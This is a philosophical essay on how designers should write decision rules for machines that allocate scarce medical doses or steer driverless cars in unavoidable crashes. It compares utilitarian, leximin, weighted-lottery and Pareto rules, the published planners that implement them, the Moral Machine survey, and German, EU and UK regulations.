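A rescuer who can't measure Ana's claim precisely can still look at both patients and decide. Someone who programs a machine to hand out the dose has to write down a method before either patient falls ill. Such a method is a *decision rule*, a procedure that takes a description of a situation and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. If the designer leaves a question open, the machine will still do something when that question comes up, and what it does may depend on a detail of the code that the designer never meant to settle it.

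### Six decisions

A rule for handing out the dose has at least six parts.

| Part of the rule | What the designer must choose | Does a theory of well-being supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Pleasure, satisfied desires, goods on a list | Yes |
| Common scale | How big a unit is for Ben compared with Ana | In part |
| Combination | Sum, extra weight for the worse off, leximin, comparison of claims | No |
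| Barred facts | Whether the rule may use age, illness, wealth or address | No |
| Ties | A coin, the first name on the list, the cheaper patient | No |
| Handover | When a person decides instead | No |

Even the first "yes" is conditional, because the designer might follow Scanlon and measure years of life or relief from pain instead of well-being. The second answer is "in part" because some theories, especially desire theories, don't provide a single scale for comparing different people's well-being.

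These decisions affect one another. Suppose Ben would gain less than Ana only because he has a chronic illness. The utilitarian rule would clearly favour Ana. But if the designer bars the machine from using diagnoses, it will predict equal gains for them, and the rule will rank them equally.

Ties are also hard to define. A computer that works to sixteen digits will rarely find two patients exactly equal, so a designer who wants to toss a coin in close cases has to choose a margin within which scores count as tied. If the margin is 1 point, a patient who scores 50 ties with a second who scores 50.8, and the second ties with a third who scores 51.6, but the third beats the first.

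### Jeremy

In the early 2000s, Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, began to study how machines could follow ethical principles, a field they called machine ethics. They started with hedonistic utilitarianism because it already looked like a calculation. For each action, the algorithm multiplies the intensity, duration and probability of each person's pleasure or displeasure and adds up the products, and the action with the highest total is the right one.

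*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a simpler version, a program called Jeremy, which leaves out duration. The user chooses one of five levels of pleasure for each person, from "very pleasurable" (2) to "very displeasurable" (−2), and one of three likelihoods (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2).

Suppose a user enters Ana's recovery as very pleasurable, Ben's as somewhat pleasurable and both as very likely, and enters nothing for the patient who dies. Saving Ana scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and saving Ben scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If Ana's recovery is instead "not very likely", saving her scores 0.4, which is less than saving Ben. If the user enters both recoveries as very pleasurable and very likely, both actions score 1.6 and Jeremy displays them as equally correct. This version doesn't account for duration, so forty very pleasurable years score the same as one very pleasurable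 afternoon.

Jeremy, an advisory program, covers all six parts. It measures pleasure, uses the same five steps for everyone, adds the amounts, ignores all other facts, and leaves ties to the user. Because it only gives advice, the user also makes every decision. Of these design choices, only measuring pleasure comes from hedonism. Adding the amounts comes from utilitarianism, and the programmers chose the five steps.

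The Andersons gave up on this theory because it can conflict with people's rights, for example by permitting someone to kill one person to save five. They turned to W. D. Ross, who held that we have several duties, such as to do good, avoid harm and keep promises, any of which can give way to a stronger one. Ross had no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger, so they tried to learn one from cases. One of their later programs, MedEthEx, advises health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It scores how far each option satisfies or violates three duties. The program used ethicists' verdicts on four of the 18 possible cases of this kind to work out a principle that covered the rest.

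That method needs verdicts that ethicists agree on. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, therefore say that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists have reached no consensus. Ethicists plainly have none on Ana and Ben's case, so the machine would have to call a person. This is sensible if someone is there to answer, but that person has no consensus to rely on either, and the patients may not have much time.

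In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interviewer asks the Andersons whether a machine could get stuck between two duties. Michael Anderson replies that if the duties are very closely tied, "simply choosing either when time is up" should be enough. A person can do that without any method, but a program needs a rule for choosing. For example, Python's built-in function for finding the largest item in a list returns the first when several are equal. If a hospital's program uses this function on records kept in alphabetical order, it will choose Ana over Ben in every tie without anyone having decided that it should.

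### A planner without dice

More recent programs can plan a series of actions and apply several moral theories. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for which the people who have to approve the system (owners, regulators or those it affects) choose the theories and may rank them. The planner checks each possible outcome of a plan and counts it against the plan if, judged by one of the theories, another plan could foreseeably have gone better. It then picks the plan with the lowest probability of such outcomes.

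In their test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbor Carla. In the simplest version, he must survive two hours until his next delivery, with a 60% chance of dying each hour, so his chance of living if he waits is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both of them live, a 15% chance that only he dies, a 15% chance that only she dies, and a 10% chance that both die. The expected number of deaths is 0.84 if he waits and 0.5 if he steals.

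A utilitarian therefore favors stealing, and someone who thinks stealing is always wrong favors waiting. If the stakeholders rank the utilitarian theory first, the planner selects stealing. If they rank the two theories equally, and these are the only two plans, it selects waiting, because waiting is wrong under the utilitarian theory only in the 84% of cases where Hal dies, whereas stealing is wrong under the other theory in every case.

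In a longer version, Kolker and colleagues treat concern for Hal and concern for Carla as separate theories. When the two theories rank equally, the chosen plan has an expected loss of 8.9 for Hal and 1.1 for Carla. When concern for Carla ranks first, her expected loss falls to zero and his rises to 10.2. Hal and Carla have the same things at stake in both runs, so the shift in risk comes only from the stakeholders' ranking.

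Kolker and colleagues leave out plans that involve choosing at random, both for simplicity and because "arguably, randomness is not acceptable in ethical decision making". Simplicity is a good reason when the program already has a great many plans to search. But they don't argue for the moral reason, which Broome's theory of claims directly challenges.

Leaving out chance doesn't get rid of ties. When the planner also has a practical goal and a budget, it settles ties between the morally best plans by choosing the one with the lowest expected cost. In the equal-stakes case, if Ana's bed is nearer, she gets the dose. That may be harmless once, but if a hospital used the rule for years, patients who are harder to reach would lose every tie.

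### A lottery on purpose

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, take the opposite view. They draw two conditions from Broome:

- People with stronger claims should have greater chances.
- A stronger claim shouldn't completely override a weaker one, so everyone with a claim should have some chance.

Always choosing the highest scores fails both conditions. It treats everyone below the cutoff alike, however strong or weak their claims, and it gives them no chance. A lottery with equal chances fails the first condition because it ignores the strength of people's claims.

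They propose drawing one person at a time. Let *c*ᵢ be the strength of person *i*'s claim, from 0 to 1, and let *C*ₜ be the sum of the claims of everyone still waiting at draw *t*. The chance that person *i* wins that draw is

*w*ᵢ,ₜ = *c*ᵢ ÷ *C*ₜ

Suppose four patients need a drug, and there are two doses. The patients' claims add up to 2.0. If Dev wins the first draw, the other three patients' claims add up to 1.4.

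| Patient | Claim | Chance in the first draw | Chance in the second, if Dev won the first | Overall chance of a dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.8 | 40% | 57% | 72% |
| Dev | 0.6 | 30% | – | 61% |
| Eli | 0.4 | 20% | 29% | 44% |
| Fay | 0.2 | 10% | 14% | 23% |

Cora's claim is four times as strong as Fay's, but her overall chance is only about three times as great, because nobody can win twice. So the chances are proportional to claims within each draw but not over the whole lottery. The two conditions don't require proportional chances at all. If Ana's claim is twice as strong as Ben's, a lottery that gives her 99% and him 1% satisfies both conditions, so a designer who accepts them still has to choose the weights.

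Jain and colleagues take Hooker's objection seriously. They would hold a lottery for a kidney if one patient had a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other 49%, but they are less sure when the chances are 99% and 1%. They suggest a partial lottery instead. With 100 kidneys, the 50 patients with the strongest claims might each get one, while the next 100 patients enter a weighted draw for the other 50. This limits the damage from very unequal draws, but it still has sharp cutoffs. The patient ranked fifty-first has to enter the draw, even if they are just as ill as the patient ranked fiftieth, who is certain of a kidney.

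Their other argument is about people who face many decisions. The *systemic exclusion rate* is the share of people whom every decision-maker turns down. Suppose four training programs each have 25 places for the same 100 applicants. If all four rank the applicants with the same software, they pick the same 25 people, and the rate is 75%. If each holds its own lottery with equal chances, the rate is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Shared software is common. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies use the same hiring vendor.

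This works only if the programs draw separately, since a single shared draw would exclude the same 75 people as before. Separate draws also help Ben very little, because he won't live to enter a second lottery. The argument applies best to jobs, school places and grants, where someone who loses can try again.

### A 2% difference, a thousand times

So far we have assumed that the machine has the true strength of each claim, but in practice it has only predictions. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that one patient would gain 51 points from treatment and another 50, a difference of 2%, and that its predictions have a typical error (standard deviation) of 5 points.

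If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and we know nothing else about the patients, the error in the gap between two patients' scores is about 5 × √2 = 7.1 points. A gap of 1 point is only 0.14 times that, so the patient with the higher score would really gain more in about 56% of such pairs. In a thousand pairs, always following the score picks the patient with more to gain about 556 times, and tossing a coin does so about 500 times. The average gain is 51 with the score and 50.5 with the coin, so choosing by coin toss lowers it by about 1%.

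When errors are purely random, the rule doesn't treat anyone very badly, since chance decides whose score comes out too low, rather as in a lottery. But errors in a model are often systematic. Suppose each of the thousand pairs has one patient from the north of the city and one from the south, and on average they would gain equally. The southern clinic keeps thinner records, so the model rates its patients one point too low. If the scores are 51 and 50 every time, the rule selects a thousand northerners and no southerners for treatment. A weighted lottery would select about 505 northerners and 495 southerners and do just as much good.

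A tired doctor could make the same mistake, but another doctor might make a different one, and some of their errors would cancel out. But Jain and colleagues don't think human inconsistency is a good substitute for a lottery, because people are often biased against the same groups. They would rather have a designer add randomness on purpose.

Scores can also be more informative for one group than for another. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) warns that if a model is better at recognizing high-risk people in one group, that group may receive almost all of the resources. Suppose there are two groups of a thousand people, and in each group a hundred will die without a drug. The model identifies exactly who they are in the first group, but assigns everyone in the second a 10% risk. If there are a hundred doses and they go to the people with the highest predicted risk, the first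 group gets them all, although the second has just as many people in danger.

This case also shows a flaw in a lottery based on scores. The hundred people in the first group have a total score of 100, and so do the thousand in the second, so each group has an even chance of winning the first dose. If the second group wins, there is a 90% chance that the dose goes to someone who doesn't need it. A person with a 10% risk of needing the drug has a 10% chance of having a full claim to it and otherwise has none, but the lottery counts this as a claim one tenth as strong as a dying person's. Better records from the second group would help its members far more than a lottery would.

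### What randomizing costs

To see what would be lost by using lotteries, Jain and colleagues used Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people who had received no assistance, 44% of whom stayed out of work for at least a year. They imagined a program with places for a quarter of these people, intended for those who would otherwise be unemployed that long. When the places went to the people with the highest predicted risk, about 63% were filled as intended, compared with the 44% expected from picking at random. More than a third still went to people who would have found work sooner.

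Giving half of the places by lottery to people near the cutoff reduced the success rate by just 0.8%. Another method did better by holding the lottery among the people about whom the model was least certain. It trained the model eleven times on different halves of the data. People whom all eleven versions ranked in the top quarter got a place, and the rest entered a draw weighted by how many versions had ranked them there. With one kind of model, this method decided 32% of the places by lot and lowered the success rate from 64.3% to 64.1%. With a less stable kind, it decided 74% by lot and lowered the rate from 62.9% to 61.5%. In a separate simulation with at least three decision-makers, a partial lottery that lowered expected success by about 2% cut the systemic exclusion rate by more than 20%.

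I think Jain and colleagues go too far when they suggest that the loss may sometimes be an illusion because the predictions were never that accurate. In the 51-to-50 example with random errors, always following the score saves half a point per dose, even though the score is wrong 44% of the time. The loss disappears only when the gap is a mistake, as it was for the southern patients. A designer who knew about that mistake could also correct the scores.

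Some decisions shouldn't involve a lottery. Jain and colleagues give the example of a criminal trial, which has to establish whether the defendant is guilty, not compare one defendant's claim with another's. When a lottery is used, an official who dislikes the result can run the program again until a friend wins, so somebody has to record each draw and make it final.

### Choosing before anyone is ill

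A rescuer who saves whoever is on the left may have an excuse if she has no time to toss a coin. A designer doesn't have that excuse, because she has months to decide and can easily program the machine to choose at random. Even a rule she picks for convenience will also act as a policy, because it will settle many cases.

A designer who writes the rule before anyone knows who will need the dose can ask which rule gives each person the best prospects, as Taurek's sea captain and Barnett's rescuer did. This makes the rule easier to justify to the people who later lose under it.

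A rule can give people fair prospects and still lead to results they resent. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) describes two fishers dividing up fishing grounds, one of which is unexplored. One division gives each an expected 10 tons of the fish they prefer, but there is only about a 1% chance that neither will envy the other once they know the catch. Another division would make one of them envious at the start, but has a 99% chance of ending without envy. When two patients need a single dose, the one who misses out will always have reason to envy the other, so a designer can equalize only their chances beforehand.

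How much this helps depends on what people already know about themselves. Hardly anyone can predict whether they will be on the left or the right of a road when a car's brakes fail, so people can consider a rule about position without knowing whether it will favor them. But people usually know whether they have a chronic illness. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 90 are healthy and 10 are chronically ill. Two people, chosen by chance, catch a fatal disease, and there is only one dose of medicine. A healthy person would gain 40 from it and a chronically ill person 20. The table shows how much someone who catches the disease can expect to gain under three rules, with ties broken by a coin toss.

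| Rule | Doesn't know her own health | Knows she is healthy | Knows she is chronically ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger gain wins | 19.9 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| Lottery weighted by gain | 19.3 | 20.7 | 7.0 |
| Fair coin | 19.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

People who knew nothing about their health and were neutral about risk would all choose the first rule. But people do know about their health, and under the first rule the ten with the chronic illness lose about nine tenths of what a coin toss would give them so that each healthy person can gain 2 points.

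We could follow Harsanyi and Rawls and ask them to imagine that they didn't know about their illness. But they would never have actually agreed to the result. It would rest on the moral claim that their illness gives them no grounds for objecting, which is what they dispute.

Age falls somewhere in between. If everyone lives from birth under a rule that favors the young, the people it puts last at 70 are the same people it put first at 20. But someone who is already 70 when the hospital adopts the rule is put last without ever having benefited from it.

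### Whether a fair process answers the question

Designers could let other people choose the rule. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) of Google DeepMind argues that the main task for theorists is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite widely different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral principles.

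In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling develop this into an account of what an AI system should be aligned with. Two common answers are that it should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling think both give too little guidance when a system affects several people. Ana and Ben's case supports this, since each intends to get the dose and the machine can't help one without leaving the other to die. Gabriel and Keeling also think these answers have the wrong kind of justification, because the answers overlook the need to justify a system's actions to the people it affects. In their view, a system should follow the principles that come out of a fair process.

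This approach has two advantages. Ana and Ben may never agree about who should have the dose, but they might agree on how to decide, and the one who loses would then have a reason to accept the result. It also doesn't have to wait for ethicists to agree, as the Andersons' method does. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Baum and Steingrüber, 2025) describes the choice between the two approaches as whether to let the affected people decide or defer to experts.

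But we still need to know which process is fair. If the town in the table holds a vote and people vote for their own interests, the rule that favors the larger gain beats the coin by 90 votes to 10. If everyone must agree, the town adopts neither. The ten could ask for their votes to count for more because they have more to lose. To decide whether those votes should count for more, we have to know how to weigh a large loss to a few people against small gains to many, which is the question we wanted the process to settle.

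In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest that impartial deliberation could identify the principles. That would rule out a vote based on self-interest, but impartial people disagree about Ana and Ben too. Harsanyi and Rawls both tried to reason impartially, and their methods pick different patients. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* starts from Gabriel's view that fair procedures come first and adds Broome's principle of proportionality. The speaker concludes that AI decision systems need some randomness, particularly because they operate on such a large scale and so many share data and models. Broome's principle makes this conclusion much more definite than anything in the idea of a fair process alone.

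Appealing to a process mostly replaces the question of which rule should decide between patients with the question of how to choose that rule. This is still worth doing, because any process that gives both patients a say should rule out pouring the medicine away or giving it to whoever comes first in the alphabet, and people may find it easier to agree on how to vote than on who should die. But Gabriel and Keeling's claim that fair processes can "generate a complete set of principles" seems too strong. A process can do that only if it has some way of ending every deadlock, which is itself a principle that somebody has to defend.

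A fair process can't make the predictions accurate either. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) separates three sources of misalignment, and fixing one doesn't fix the others: the system's objective may be wrong, the people responsible may be unable to check what it does, or it may serve some people at the expense of others. If the town chose leximin through a process that satisfied everybody, but the southern clinic's records made its sickest patients look healthier than they were, the machine would follow the agreed rule and still pass over the people who were worst off. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to keep evaluating such systems and give the people they affect a way to contest the decisions.

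## Rules for cars that cannot avoid harming someone

If the rescuer gives Ben the dose, Ana dies of her illness, but if a driverless car swerves to miss one person and hits another, it kills the second person. Most of us think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, so a rule that seems right for handing out medicine may be wrong for steering.

Philippa Foot compared two cases. The driver of a runaway trolley can stay on a track where it will kill five workmen, or steer onto another where it will kill one. A surgeon can kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people would let the driver turn but would not let the surgeon operate, though either act would kill one person and save five. Foot's explanation is that the driver will kill somebody either way, whereas the surgeon must choose between killing one person and letting five die.

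Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, offers a case closer to ordinary traffic. A motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car can brake and let the skid continue, which will kill the crowd, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, which will kill him but deflect the skid. If harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks it is permitted to brake, because ramming the motorcyclist would be killing, while braking would only let the crowd die.

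People on a road are also connected to the danger in different ways. The passenger chose the trip and benefits from it. A pedestrian may have stepped out against the light, or may be standing on the pavement with no part in the accident. In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White (2018) separate the people "involved" in a crash from the "uninvolved", and object to simple harm minimization because it ignores this difference. The carmaker may also owe its passengers protection that it doesn't owe strangers.

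Finally, the dose was certain to work, but a car has only probabilities.

### One car and five people

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) gives an example with invented numbers. Four pedestrians stumble into the road from behind a parked car. The driverless car can either brake, and still hit them, or swerve into a wall.

| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Expected deaths |
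|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 99% | 5% | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 1% | 99% | 1.03 |

The rules from earlier sections divide over it:

| Rule | What it compares | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | 3.81 against 1.03 | Swerve |
| Passenger first | 99% against 1% | Brake |
| Best chance for whoever has the worst | 5% against 1% | Brake |
| Largest loss to any one person | Swerving costs the passenger 98 points of survival, braking costs each pedestrian 94 | Brake |
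| Pareto principle | Better for four people, worse for one | None |

### Raising the lowest chance

Leben (2017) proposes the third rule in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each action, then picks the action whose lowest chance is highest. Leben takes the rule from Rawls. It is supposed to be what self-interested people would agree to if they didn't know which of the five they would be.

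Small changes in the estimates can reverse the choice. If the pedestrians had a 1% chance of surviving being hit and the passenger had a 5% chance of surviving a crash into the wall, the car would swerve, even though the expected number of deaths would have changed very little.

The choice also depends on how the car handles ties. When the lowest figures are equal, the car sets them aside, compares the next lowest, and picks at random if nothing separates the actions. Suppose the passenger's chance of surviving a crash into the wall were 5%, the same as a pedestrian's chance when hit. If the car removes every copy of the tied figure, as Philosophical Disquisitions' description suggests, it is left with one person at 99% if it brakes and four people at 99% if it swerves. It then picks at random between almost certainly saving one person and almost certainly saving four. Leximin removes only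 one copy at a time, so the car would next compare a second pedestrian's 5% if it brakes with 99% if it swerves, and would swerve. A programmer could easily implement one rule while intending the other.

The rule may also reward carelessness, since it protects whoever is most likely to die. It would favor a cyclist without a helmet over one with a helmet. Leben replies that such dilemmas are rare and that helmets are useful the rest of the time, which seems right.

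Keeling criticized Leben's maximin rule in 2018, using an axiom from expected utility theory. Roughly, if being unharmed is better than a broken arm, and a broken arm is better than death, then a small enough chance of death is worth taking to save the arm. Anyone who rides in an ambulance to have a fracture set accepts something like this. A person who reasons by maximin can't accept it, because the worst possible outcome of the ride is a fatal crash, however unlikely.

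Keeling's second objection is more serious. Rawls's bargainers were dividing up basic goods, and survival is plausibly one of those, but it isn't obvious that a *chance* of survival is. In Leben's version, they are choosing among gambles for survival. Suppose you are equally likely to be any of the five people. If the car brakes, your chance of living is (0.99 + 4 × 0.05) ÷ 5, or about 24%. If it swerves, your chance is (0.01 + 4 × 0.99) ÷ 5, or about 79%. Cautious people turn down some gambles with good averages to avoid a bad result, but here the only results are living and dying, so even the most cautious person would want the higher chance of living.

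Leben could answer that Rawls didn't let his bargainers use probabilities. But Leben's rule already uses them, and the car has counted the people, so it would be odd to tell the bargainers that a pedestrian has a 5% chance but not that there are four pedestrians.

The rule's defenders would do better to drop the argument from the bargain and appeal to complaints. The passenger would lose 98 points and no pedestrian would lose more than 94, so the passenger has the strongest complaint if we refuse to add different people's complaints together. This position is coherent, but it has the same weakness as in the dose case, because a difference of four points decides the outcome.

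### When swerving costs nobody anything

Keeling has also proposed a rule for the narrower set of cases in which the Pareto principle ranks one way of distributing the harm above all the others. Other things being equal, a manufacturer is justified in programming the car to choose that distribution. In Keeling's example, a driverless car rounds a blind bend on a country road and meets a speeding car. If it brakes, its passenger and the other driver will both most likely die. If it leaves the road, its passenger will most likely die and the other driver will live.

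The car should leave the road, because its passenger would die either way and leaving saves the other driver. Keeling argues that utilitarians, contractualists like Scanlon, and people who care about the difference between killing and letting die can all agree on this. It is the only part of the problem that can be settled by considering well-being and the Pareto principle alone.

Small differences in the estimates can end this agreement. Suppose the passenger's chance of survival is 5% if the car brakes and 4% if it leaves the road, while the other driver's chance rises from 5% to 99%. Leaving the road is slightly worse for the passenger, so the principle no longer applies. Real estimates will almost always differ by a point or two, so a designer who wants the rule to cover many crashes has to decide how large a loss the car may ignore, and therefore how to trade one person's chances against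 another's.

### Four principles in one formula

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that makes such trades continually. At each moment it generates many possible paths and estimates the risk to every road user on each one. A person's risk, *R*ᵢ, is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimate harm from the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. They deliberately left out age, gender and quality of life.

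The planner first discards paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, such as a tight overtake past some cyclists, unless nothing better is available. It then scores the rest. When it has a safe enough path, comfort and speed count as well as risk. Otherwise only risk counts:

*J*(risk) = *w*(B)·*J*(B) + *w*(E)·*J*(E) + *w*(M)·*J*(M) − *w*(B)·*J*(R)

The *w*s are weights, and the lowest score wins. The four terms are:

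- *J*(B), the average of everyone's risk. This is the utilitarian part.
- *J*(E), the average gap |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| between pairs of people, which penalizes unequal risks.
- *J*(M), the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. This part comes from Rawls.
- *J*(R), the sum of *r*ᵢ*R*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ says how far person *i* is responsible for the danger. It runs from 0 to just under 1, and it reduces how much the average counts that person's risk.

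We can apply the first three terms to the case of the car and the wall. We use each person's chance of dying as the measure of both risk and harm, and set every weight and the power to 1.

| Action | Average risk | Inequality | Greatest harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.762 | 0.376 | 0.95 | 2.088 |
| Swerve | 0.206 | 0.392 | 0.99 | 1.588 |

With equal weights, the planner makes the car swerve in this case, the same result as under the utilitarian rule. Two of its three terms, inequality and greatest harm, favor braking, but by so little that they would need about ten times the weight of the third, the average, to change the outcome.

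The responsibility term can change that, but the formula needs a correction first. As printed, it divides total risk by the number of people but doesn't divide the responsibility sum. With five people, increasing the danger to anyone with an *r* above 0.2 would therefore lower the combined value of the two terms, which Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to prevent. If we divide both sums by five, the car still swerves when the pedestrians are half responsible, but it brakes once their *r* passes about two thirds. So the passenger's life may depend on how much blame somebody assigns to people who stumble into a road. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that a car can't tell a careless pedestrian from one running away from an attacker.

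They compared this ethical planner with a "selfish" one, which minimizes only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. All three drove through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some written to be dangerous. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the test left out responsibility and gave the other factors equal weight. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own risk was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, but pedestrians and cyclists faced much less risk under the ethical one. They still faced more than anyone else, because they have no metal around them. The harm in the simulated accidents mostly followed the same pattern. But the ethical planner caused about as much harm as the selfish one to some of the people outside the car, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to imperfect estimates and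 a small number of accidents.

It is encouraging that a small increase in the passenger's risk brought a larger reduction in other people's, so the selfish planner had been giving its passenger little extra safety. But the test doesn't establish which weights are right, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave that to social consensus.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, put the first three terms into a system that learns to drive by trial and error, using recorded traffic from six American cities. The terms limit how much risk the system may create while it pursues an ordinary driving reward. It earns 25 points for reaching the destination and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. The ethical terms are meant to supply what these figures leave out. Still, a designer has rated running over a pedestrian as equal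 to driving off the road, perhaps without thinking of it as a moral claim.

### Asking the public

If the weights should come from social consensus, we could ask people. The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, showed website visitors a driverless car about to kill one of two groups and asked them to choose which. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, the survey collected 40 million responses, in ten languages, from 233 countries and territories. People strongly preferred to save the larger group. Saving the young was the third strongest preference worldwide, and many people also favored those of high social status. The answers fell into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters of countries, with too few African participants to form a cluster of their own.

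The website did not let people choose to treat both groups alike. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added that option in a study of fewer than a thousand people, the share who wanted to save the person of higher status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% wanted to ignore age. About 53% still preferred to spare people obeying the traffic rules. The preference for larger groups is also in doubt, because the study's results have been read in opposite ways. A recent book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair reports that 81.6% still wanted to save more lives and 17.9% wanted equal treatment, but Hölzer reads the study's supplementary data as showing that 17.9% wanted to save more lives and 81.6% wanted equal treatment.

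The survey partly measured what people do when they have to discriminate. In its scenarios, the car also knows exactly who will die, which no real car does.

Even a better survey could only tell us what people prefer. If everyone preferred saving executives over homeless people, that still wouldn't justify a car in doing so. Paulo and Kirchmair try to allow for this by favoring policies that fit both public opinion and the leading moral theories, and using human rights to break ties. Opinion and theory are both divided on whether age should count, so they turn to the right to equality, which favors ignoring it. But Hölzer points out that human rights may only repeat a moral argument that was already considered, and that they can rule out options without picking one.

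*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learned directly from people's judgments. It takes over when braking can't prevent a collision, and chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and a codebook that gives the utilitarian answer to each, meaning the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties. Two people with no training in ethics then compared pairs of actions and judged which was more ethical. A second program used these answers to learn a score *S* for each action, assuming that the chance of a rater preferring action A to action B is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*S*(B) − *S*(A))). This chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A's score is 2 higher. The researchers then trained the driving program mainly to earn high scores.

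With human feedback, the program gave the utilitarian answer in only 42.5% of the test scenarios. Without it, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the program accurately learned this preference.

There is reason to doubt that explanation. Swerving left was the utilitarian answer in half of the 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have scored about 50%. The program trained on feedback never swerved left. A preference for heroism or inaction can't explain why it sometimes swerved right but never left, so part of the result is probably a training failure. Mbrice and colleagues also found that the learned score had overfitted to noise in the raters' answers. The two accuracy figures may not be comparable either, since 42.5% is 17 of the 40 test scenarios, but no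 whole number of scenarios out of 40 gives 90.3%. And if the explanation is right, the program learned what two students admire, which isn't a measure of anyone's well-being or a theory of fairness.

### What the law keeps out

Lawmakers have mostly told designers what a car must ignore. In 2017 a German government commission published 20 ethical rules for automated driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these rules put human life before property and bar crash algorithms from using personal attributes. The ninth rule names age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It adds that the people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who aren't involved.

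Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving turned part of this into law. According to Hölzer, it requires a car's accident-avoidance system to aim to avoid and reduce harm, to give human life the highest priority, and, if it can't avoid endangering one life or another, not to weigh them by personal characteristics. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles has the same ban and also forbids cars to put the lives of people inside ahead of those outside. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead calls for safety principles that aim at the standard of a careful and competent human driver, without specifying whom to spare. Workshops and surveys described by the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund found broad British support for protecting all road users equally.

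A car that follows the ban on personal characteristics cannot use most of the guidance a theory of well-being could provide. Suppose it can swerve left, with a 30% chance of killing a 20-year-old, or right, with a 60% chance of killing a 70-year-old, and each would otherwise live to 80. The expected loss is 0.3 × 60 = 18 years of life on the left and 0.6 × 10 = 6 years on the right. Because the car may not consider age, it compares only the probabilities and swerves left, where the expected loss is three times as great. The ban also covers illness and disability, so the car can compare how many people are in danger, how likely they are to die and how badly it might injure them, but not how much life each of them would lose.

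The ban also affects Leben's rule. Leben says a designer could add quality-adjusted life years to it, which would be illegal in Germany. Even without that addition, the rule needs each person's chance of surviving, and the same impact is more likely to kill an 80-year-old than a 25-year-old. A car that can't use age may misjudge who is least likely to survive.

Someone can support the ban and still agree that the 20-year-old has more to lose. The best argument for the ban is probably that everyone has an equal claim not to be killed by a car, however long or good the rest of their life would have been. This principle of fairness conflicts with choosing whom to save by adding up well-being.

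According to Hölzer, current cars can't reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and they can't always count the people in a group. Children are also harder to detect because they are small, so a car may protect them less well than adults even though nobody programmed it to.

### Whether to brake

United Nations Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their own lane while a human stands by to take over. Hölzer lists three conditions under which such a car may swerve to avoid a crash:

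- Swerving is at least as safe as braking, for the occupants and for other road users.
- The car won't hit anyone in its new path.
- No vehicle in the new lane has to brake so hard that its driver loses control.

If we read the first condition as protecting each group separately, this comes close to a Pareto principle with braking as the default. The car may swerve if nobody is worse off for it. In the example with the wall, it would have to brake.

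Hölzer, who works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz, would extend that default to crash dilemmas generally until cars can foresee the results of swerving. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, bases a similar rule on how moral and legal responsibilities fall on the people involved. Under his rule, a car shouldn't swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others, even if it would be right to divert the trolley.

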